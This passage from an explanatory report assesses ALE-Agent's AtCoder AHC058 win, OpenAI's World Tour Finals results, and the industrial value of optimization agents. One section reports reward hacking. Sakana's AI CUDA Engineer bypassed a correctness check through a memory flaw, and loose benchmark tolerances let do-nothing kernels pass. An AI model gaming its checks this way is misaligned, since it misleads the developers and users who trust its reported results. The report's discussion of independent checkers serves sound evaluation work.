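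ALE-Agent came 154th in AHC046, in the top 16 percent, without expert advice in its prompts. It came 21st in AHC047 on 18 May 2025, in the top 2 percent.

During AHC047, the agent improved its program from one that would have placed 82nd to one that placed 21st. Sakana AI credits the rise to simulated annealing with a more varied and efficient set of moves. The agent also found a faster way to calculate the score using the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur. If an event happens λ times on average, the chance that it happens at least once is about 1 − e^(−λ), or 86 percent for λ = 2. A program can calculate this in one step instead of working through every way the event could happen, so it has time to try more moves.

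CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) gives the agent's finishes before AHC058 as 8th to 53rd place, but this range excludes its result in at least one earlier contest, AHC046.

We can roughly estimate the agent's performance from these places. According to Imajuku and colleagues, 23.8 percent of human results reach a performance of 1600, and 8.5 percent reach 2000. So a place in the top 16 percent probably means a performance between 1600 and 2000, and 53rd place among 1,000 entrants probably means one above 2000. If AHC046 was the only result outside CNews' range, the agent's average performance, including the win, was probably above 2000, compared with a human average of 1260.

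### What a rating of 2592 means

Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* gives the agent a "virtual rating" of 2592 after AHC058, about 200 points short of red, AtCoder's top colour band. Its 66th place is in the top 1 or 2 percent if "active" contestants are the roughly 6,000 people who took part in the two years to May 2025.

The rating may overstate the agent's reliability, because AtCoder's formula gives the most weight to a contestant's best results. In the 2025 benchmark, o4-mini-high had uneven results, so its rating put it in the top 11.8 percent of people, while its average performance put it only in the top 22.3 percent.

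The rating formula AtCoder used in 2023 shows how much a single win can raise an agent's rating. Suppose an agent performs at 2400 in each of nine contests and then wins a tenth with a performance of 3400.

| | After nine contests | After the win | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 2400 | 2500 | +100 |
| Rating | about 2300 | about 2630 | about +330 |

The performances in this example are invented, but the final rating is close to ALE-Agent's. So an agent with a rating of 2592 could be one that usually performs at around 2400 and once did far better. The real effect of AHC058 was probably smaller, because short contests have counted half as much as long ones since 2025.

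The formula is also biased in the other direction, because it rates newcomers below their usual performance. The gap is still about 100 points after nine contests. This may be why, over ten problems in the 2025 benchmark, ALE-Agent ranked in the top 6.8 percent of people by average performance but only in the top 8.6 percent by rating.

Sakana AI itself writes that AI does not yet always match or surpass top humans, and it names more consistent results as a goal.

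### Which weaknesses remained?

In 2025, Sakana AI reported that its agent struggled with two-week contests, problems that needed methods other than simulated annealing, and designing algorithms from experimental results. AHC058 was a short contest that suited annealing, so the win is weak evidence that any of this had changed.

Long contests take away much of the agent's advantage. In four hours, the agent can try hundreds of approaches, while a person can try only a few. In two weeks, people have time to study the problem and find more sophisticated methods, which Imajuku and colleagues found harder for AI to match. ALE-Agent's lower benchmark results in long contests are consistent with this explanation, though the agent's four-hour limit may also explain them.

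Running the agent for a full ten-day contest would cost about $78,000 at the AHC058 rate of about $325 an hour. In January 2026, Sakana AI still listed tasks lasting several days or more as a future challenge. It said it wanted the agent to rely less on large numbers of model calls and to manage its own work better.

The agent's preference for annealing also shows in its best results. It used annealing in AHC047, in AHC058, and in the benchmark run on AHC039 that would have earned fifth place. In AHC058 it used the method in a way the problem's author had not expected. This was an advance, but it does not help with problems where annealing is the wrong choice.

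As for experiments, Hiroomi Nochide did not find the insight he was looking for in the agent's AHC058 logs. That weakness seems to have persisted, though the agent still won the contest.

### A problem that was hard for language models

The problem in AHC060, two contests after ALE-Agent's win, was difficult for language models, and its author lists this among the reasons for choosing it. In the slides *日本橋ハーフマラソン 2026冬*, dated 4 February 2026, tomerun (2026) writes that language models struggled terribly when they had to do everything themselves.

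In this problem, a program collects ice cream by moving through a network of trees and shops for 10,000 turns, and it may not go straight back the way it came. Each tree adds a white or red scoop to the cone, and the program can use a turn to change a white tree to red. The aim is to deliver many different sequences of scoops to the shops.

tomerun also liked the problem because a greedy method could do well without annealing or beam search. The slides show how a simple program improves step by step:

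| Program | Score | Equivalent place |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random and never changes a tree | 36,687 | 618 |
| Moves at random and sometimes changes a tree to red | 86,494 | 438 |
| Looks one step ahead for a useful delivery | 97,260 | 380 |
| Looks up to eight steps ahead | 148,998 | 157 |
| Also changes trees to red more often | 159,548 | 88 |
| Also varies how far it looks ahead | 164,736 | 43 |
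| Plans whole routes between shops and picks which tree to change | 169,748 | 11 |
| Uses this greedy method inside a beam search | 175,159 | 3 |

Several of these improvements come from watching a program run and working out what limits it, which Sakana AI had described as difficult for its agent. For example, the program that looks eight steps ahead can spend too long searching for new sequences with the current colours. Raising the chance of changing a white tree from 1–2 percent to 5–30 percent produced new short sequences sooner and gained the program 69 places.

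But tomerun does not name the models or say how long they worked, and the remark is not about ALE-Agent. An agent that tests thousands of programs might find a better percentage by trial and error. Annealing also proved useful, and many of the top contestants used it to decide when each tree should turn red, while a greedy method found the route. This surprised tomerun because each change is slow to evaluate, so the search can try relatively few.

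By August 2026, AtCoder had a much higher opinion of AI's abilities. It wrote that recent systems, given only the problem statement, could do many of the tasks in its heuristic contests at a high level, including finding an approach, writing the program and improving it based on the results.

### The 2025 world final

The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring the strongest contestants to Tokyo. AtCoder invites 12 people to each division based on their results over a season of qualifying and regular contests. In 2025, an OpenAI model joined the heuristic division as an extra competitor.

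Sakana AI dated this final to August in its announcement of the AHC058 win, but it took place on 16 July. On Friday 18 July, Edwards (2025) reported in *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* that the final had been held that Wednesday.

The contestants had ten hours to work on one problem. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won with 1,812,272,558,909 points, and OpenAI's model came second with 1,654,675,725,406, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). Dębiak's score was about 9.5 percent higher. The model had led for most of the contest. Dębiak, who had once worked at OpenAI, was exhausted by the end.

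OpenAI's model worked without human help and under the same rules as the finalists. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that OpenAI, which sponsored the event, did not disclose which model it used. Understanding AI describes it as an internal model trained to be especially good at reasoning tasks.

ALE-Agent was not one of the finalists, but Sakana AI later reported that the agent's score on the same problem was equivalent to fifth place (Kosuke Nakago, 2025, *Sakana AIが推進する生成AI研究の方向性*). That would put it behind OpenAI's model but ahead of most of the human finalists.

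This result is better than expected for a contestant ranked 66th, and it came on a problem with more than twice the time limit of a short contest. It suggests that, five months before its win, ALE-Agent could already compete with the world's best on a suitable problem. But like the win, it is a single result, and a contestant's best results are weak evidence of how they will do next time.

### The 2026 heuristic final

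A year later, an OpenAI agent again faced the human finalists. The heuristic final now lasted two days but still had one problem. According to Understanding AI, the organisers chose the problem to favour people.

In the problem, as Ahn Hye-min describes it in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, a program must place mirrors, beam splitters and light-absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid to produce 100 different, randomly set levels of brightness, such as 0.214 or 0.731. It can change the parts at most 200 times, so it cannot rebuild the layout for every level.

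A simplified design shows why the limit matters. Suppose the stage has ten beams, the first with a brightness of 1/2 and each later beam half as bright as the one before, and the program can switch a beam on or off with one change. Together, the beams can produce any brightness between 0 and 1 to within about 0.001. But two random levels differ, on average, in five of the ten beams, so going through all 100 levels in a random order would take about 500 changes, two and a half times the limit. A good design must be precise and need few changes to get from one level to the next.

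OpenAI's agent finished close to the maximum of 50 billion points, about seven times the best human's score. A human had briefly led on the second day. Under the rules, AtCoder was to base the final ranking on new inputs, as it does in long contests.

The size of a score gap depends on how the problem awards points, so a score seven times as high does not mean a program is seven times as good. Psyho instead guessed, in comments to Understanding AI, that people would have needed a few extra days or longer to catch up, but he cautioned that nobody could give an exact figure.

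### The 2026 algorithm final

The next day, OpenAI's system entered the algorithm division, where problems have exact answers. A year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to compete there. This time the system solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), and none of the 12 finalists solved problem C or E.

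The Chinese contestant jiangly solved problem A before the AI system that went on to win. After two hours, the system had tried problems D and E several times without success. It solved D after about three hours and E after nearly six, following five wrong answers.

Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved everything in under an hour. Psyho thought its persistence was new, since AI systems used to either find a solution quickly or make no progress.

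Minaiev described the system as a model with a small harness, or scaffold, that lets it use more computation while it works. The model had no internet access and was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to the public that week. Minaiev said OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

Other contests with exact answers show similar progress. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, an OpenAI system narrowly missed a bronze medal in 2024 and ranked sixth against 330 people in 2025. Nvidia's Ultra-CC scored 535.4 points during the 2026 event, against 498.27 for the best human, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026).

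### A regular contest and a final

The three heuristic contests in which AI systems did best against people differed in several ways.

| | AHC058, December 2025 | World final, July 2025 | World final, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | ALE-Agent | OpenAI model | OpenAI agent |
| Human contestants | about 804, open entry | 12, by invitation | 12, by invitation |
| Time | 4 hours | 10 hours | 2 days |
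| AI's place | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| AI's score compared with the best human's | 0.08% higher | 8.7% lower | about 7 times as high |

The scores in the last row come from problems with different scoring rules, so the percentages are not directly comparable. For example, the logarithmic scale in AHC058 makes differences look smaller.

A regular contest has far more entrants than a final, but most have little chance of winning, and the strongest contestants can skip it. In a final, every opponent has earned an invitation through a season of good results. Still, the large field in AHC058 made the win harder in one respect, because the agent had to beat whoever had the best day out of hundreds of people.

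The time limit matters at least as much, because making many attempts helps most in short contests. A final gives people more time to experiment and rethink their approach, and AtCoder places its format between those of short and long contests. The 2026 result is therefore better evidence than AHC058 that AI can beat top experts when they have time to think. But a long contest lasts one to two weeks, and Psyho's estimate of a few more days suggests that people might have caught up with OpenAI's agent in that time.

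### How the December win looks now

ALE-Agent's win is the first known victory by an AI system in a regular AHC, but it was a smaller advance than it seemed. Five months earlier, OpenAI's model had beaten 11 of the 12 finalists in a ten-hour contest. It might also have won a four-hour contest against a weaker field if it had entered one. ALE-Agent was first partly because Sakana AI kept entering it in regular contests, with AtCoder's permission.

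The later results make it harder to dismiss the win as a lucky exception. The agent's margin was so small that it could easily have lost to yosupo. But if it had, another AI system would probably have won a similar contest before long.

Ultra-CC's results show how much luck can affect a single run. After the 2026 Olympiad, its developers ran a more general version of the system on the same problems several times. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The average was well above the best human's score, but at least one run fell below it. ALE-Agent had one run in AHC058, and its lead was far smaller.

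For ALE-Agent, Sakana AI combined two companies' models with expert advice, written insights and thousands of model calls. Seven months later, OpenAI won the 2026 final with a newer model and, according to Minaiev, only a small harness. This suggests that better models can take over some of the work that an elaborate scaffold did in 2025. OpenAI may not have used less computation, though, because even a small harness can use a lot of it.

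## Does the result carry over to optimization problems in industry?

The approach carries over to companies whose plans a computer can score correctly. Google and several of its customers already use a system much like ALE-Agent. But writing a correct scoring function can be harder than improving the score. No company is publicly known to use ALE-Agent itself in its operations.

### The claim

Sakana AI says AHC problems relate to industrial challenges such as logistics and factory scheduling, and compares the layered machines of AHC058 to supply chains and manufacturing processes. VentureBeat's article *Why Sakana AI’s big win is a big deal for the future* made the broader claim that "if an enterprise can measure a goal, the agent can optimize it," and named vehicle routing, server load balancing and resource allocation as direct applications.

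A specialist typically works out with a client how to score a plan, and engineers then write a program that finds plans with good scores. If an agent can write the program, the client only has to supply the scoring method. Sakana AI's staff told VentureBeat that clients without technical training could one day adjust the constraints themselves until they liked the result.

The contests have ties to industry, since an optimization company hosted AHC058 and some of the people the agent beat solve optimization problems for a living. Sponsorship is weaker evidence of such ties, because a company may sponsor a contest to recruit programmers. The electronics maker Kyocera has no obvious need to plan meal deliveries, though the railway company JR West might well have scheduling problems of this kind.

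### What a contest supplies

Contestants start with several things that a company may have to produce first.

| | In an AHC | In a company |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A complete written statement | Rules that may exist only in employees' heads |
| Score | A finished program | A program that someone has to write and check |
| Test inputs | A generator that makes as many as needed | Past records, which may not resemble next year's |
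| Constraints | Fixed for the whole contest | Change with contracts, staff and equipment |

The chemical company BASF had trouble with the first of these. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, quote its head of global supply chain, Goetz Krabbe, as saying that several attempts to model the company's supply network with fixed rules had failed. The model that finally worked, which a contest would have supplied in the problem statement, also had to imitate the decisions that employees make every day.

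Even a simple score involves choices. Suppose a company scores delivery plans by distance alone. Plan A covers 500 km and delivers everything on time, while plan B covers 460 km and makes 12 deliveries late. Plan B gets the better score. But if a kilometre costs $1 and each late delivery costs $10 in refunds, A costs $500 and B costs $580, so an agent that minimizes distance would choose the more expensive plan.

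The online retailer Coolblue had to make such choices when it used an AI system to improve its sales forecasts. The score combined accuracy over the first 7 days with accuracy over the full 28, and added a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low, because those leave the shop without stock. After 200 rounds, the system had reduced the forecast error by more than 5 percent. Without the penalty, the average error might have been lower, but the shop might have run out of stock more often.

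### What happens when the score is wrong

An optimizer searches for whatever raises the score, including ways to exploit mistakes in the scoring program. Researchers call such exploitation reward hacking. Sakana AI had a public case of it ten months before AHC058.

On 20 February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. The agent starts from an operation in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and has language models write faster and faster versions, each of which must give the same results as the original. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 such tasks in the KernelBench benchmark, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186. A few operations supposedly ran at least 50 times as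 fast.

Sakana AI advertised that its AI CUDA Engineer could speed up common operations by 10 to 100 times, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Outside programmers could not reproduce the gains. By 24 February, Sakana AI had admitted that the system had sometimes bypassed the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the testing program. The company apologised and promised a revised paper. It had already found the system reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and discarded those tests, so it knew such exploits were possible but missed this one.

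The benchmark also had faults. In some tasks, the correct results were so small that rounding errors could outweigh them. If the correct numbers are all around 0.000002 and the checker accepts any error up to 0.00001, a kernel that always returns zero passes, and it is extremely fast because it calculates nothing. Other tasks compared the new kernel with a needlessly slow original, and each task used only one size of input.

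The revised paper came out in September. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran an updated version of the system on 200 of the tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. Without the faulty tasks, the average fell to 1.49. Some kernels had achieved fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. (The 3.13 is not a correction of February's 1.52, which was a median over successful tasks only.)

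They also built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel with varied starting values and several input settings, and measures its speed in more than one way. The best speed-up there was about 2.5 times, which is still useful for about $5 in model fees per kernel but far below 100 times. Some kernels also lost speed on input sizes not used in the optimization, while others stayed faster. A company that tunes a delivery program on last month's orders takes the same risk with new orders.

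*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of thousands of runs with three leading models, calls reward hacking a central failure mode of systems that improve code by repeatedly testing it. The study covers algorithms as well as GPU kernels, so the problem is not limited to GPU code.

AHC problems offer some protection because the contestant's program only prints a plan, and a separate judge checks and scores it. A company can check and score a delivery route or a production schedule the same way. The check will still miss anything its author forgot to include, such as a driver's lunch break. Sakana AI has told VentureBeat that future agents might write their own scores for goals that people struggle to define. Having someone other than the agent check the score would then be even more important.

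### A faster program for a human team

ShinkaEvolve, another Sakana AI system, improved ALE-Agent's benchmark programs and later helped people in a different kind of contest. Team Unagi, which includes Sakana AI research scientist Takuya Akiba, used it in the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest, which the team won (Akiba, 2025). This international competition allows teams of any size and any use of AI. The 2025 task was to map an unknown maze with as few queries as possible.

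The team had turned its observations of the maze into a long logical formula and given it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying every condition. This worked but was slow for large mazes. The team then gave its code to ShinkaEvolve and asked for a version that made the solver faster. The system made 320 attempts at a total cost of about $60.

| Maze | Before | After | Speed-up |
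|---|---|---|---|
| 18 rooms | 2.86 seconds | 0.44 seconds | 6.5 times |
| 24 rooms | 127 seconds | 13 seconds | about 10 times |

Mazes with 30 rooms became practical to solve. The most important change was a new way to describe the maze. The team's formula specified which door of one room connects to which door of another. ShinkaEvolve's version first specifies which room a door leads to and settles the exact door later. If each of 24 rooms has six doors, the solver now chooses among 24 rooms and then among six doors, instead of among 144 doors at once. Team members later used the same idea by hand in programs for other problems.

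This case is closer to ordinary industrial work than AHC058 was. People chose the method and wrote a working program, and the AI system improved one slow part whose speed was easy to measure. The case shows what such a system can add to an expert team, but not whether it could have replaced the team.

### Two weeks on a puzzle

ALE-Agent worked for four hours, while an industrial project can last for months. A November 2026 project suggests that newer agents can keep improving a program for much longer than ALE-Agent did. In *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver*, Healey (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that solves Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

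One Claude session ran for 14 days and delegated work to about 430 other agents. Healey wrote none of the code. The model use would have cost about $3,500 at the normal price per call, but Healey had a $100 subscription. The tests also took 15,000 processor-hours, or about 1.7 years on a single virtual processor.

The program solved 24 levels that no published solver had managed. With ten minutes per level, it solved 10 more than the leading rival, Festival, on a standard collection of 3,272 levels, and 18 more on another of 10,043. These gains are 0.3 and 0.2 percent, but no earlier program had solved the remaining levels. On levels that other solvers can handle, it took less than a third of the time in total.

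Healey had planned for cheating. A separate program, which the agents could not edit, replayed every solution move by move. The agents also proposed rules for discarding hopeless positions early. Healey's tests checked each rule against 2,632 known solutions and rejected any rule that would have discarded one of them. This caught two faulty rules, and Healey found no sign of deliberate cheating.

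Sokoban has exact rules, thousands of test levels and solutions that a computer can check instantly. Companies often lack the equivalent for their own problems. The project also had a person who set the goals and steered the work throughout, often by dictating instructions to a phone.

### Systems already at work in companies

The best evidence from industry concerns AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that uses Gemini models and works on the same principle as ALE-Agent. One of its programs helps Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the program had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The task is very close to an AHC problem because the program is a heuristic for fitting jobs onto machines. The gain would be worth little to a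 small firm, but for Google it amounts to 7,000 machines in every million.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) later reported that the agent had found a better rule for reorganizing stored data in Spanner, a Google database, which reduced the extra writing to storage by 20 percent. The agent also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory. This took two days, while people had needed months for similar work.

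Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report these results:

| Company | What the agent improved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| FM Logistic | Routes through a warehouse | 10.4% |
| Kinaxis | Forecasts for supply chains | Over 22% more accurate, over 90% less running time |
| Klarna | Training of a machine-learning model | Twice the throughput |
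| JetBrains | Speed of its programming software | 15–20% |

FM Logistic's gain is the most relevant to ALE-Agent's specialty, and it improved on routes the company had already optimized heavily. Kinaxis got its figures in early tests on benchmark data, which is weaker evidence than a program in daily use. Klarna's search took three weeks and nearly 6,000 programs, and the results had to be reproducible bit for bit (InfoQ, 2026). That is more programs than ALE-Agent made model calls in AHC058, and the search lasted 126 times as long.

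Google chose these examples to sell a product, so they show that such gains are possible but not how often customers get them. Each customer must also supply a working program to start from and a scoring program that gives the same result every time. At JetBrains, engineers still control the tests, the review and the decision to release.

ALE-Agent has no comparable record. In January 2026, it was proprietary, and Sakana AI was using it for internal development and trial projects with companies. In June, Sakana AI launched its first commercial product, Marlin, and it lists ALE-Agent among the research behind Marlin. But Marlin is a research tool that produces a report and slides on a topic the user enters, and it does not plan routes or production.

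### What would repay a $1,300 run?

A run as expensive as the one in AHC058 pays for itself within a year if it saves a company at least $1,300 in that time. For an activity that costs $1 million a year, that is a saving of 0.13 percent.

The company also has to recoup the cost of the run only once per program, not once per plan. ALE-Agent's winning program makes a new plan in two seconds without calling a language model. If a company used such a program on 250 working days, the run would work out to $5.20 a day.

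This sum leaves out most of the work. Someone has to describe the problem and define how plans are scored (modelling), make sure the plans are usable (checking), and adapt the program when the business changes (upkeep). Suppose these cost $60,000, $20,000 and $20,000 in the first year. The total is then $101,300, and the agent's run is about 1 percent of it.

| Yearly cost of the activity | Saving needed to repay the run alone | Saving needed to repay everything in the first year |
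|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1.3% | impossible |
| $1 million | 0.13% | 10.1% |
| $10 million | 0.013% | 1.0% |
| $100 million | 0.0013% | 0.1% |

VentureBeat's article says that a few thousand dollars spent once can save millions a year. That is plausible for the company in the last row, which would save $1 million with a 1 percent improvement, but the companies in the first two rows could not save that much.

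FM Logistic's result illustrates a middling case. The new routes save more than 15,000 km of staff travel a year. If staff travel at 10 km per hour, and a worker and vehicle cost $30 per hour, that is 1,500 hours, or $45,000. The saving would repay a $1,300 run in 11 days. With the other invented costs, and $20,000 a year in upkeep after the first year, the project would break even only in its fourth year. FM Logistic probably did better, since it already had an optimized routing program and so had less modelling to do.

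A company should also compare the agent's saving with what the best cheap alternative would save. A company that still plans by hand might get most of the benefit from an ordinary greedy program or commercial software. For a company that already employs someone like yosupo, the only gain to weigh against the $1,300 cost would be the agent's lead of about 3 percent in apples.
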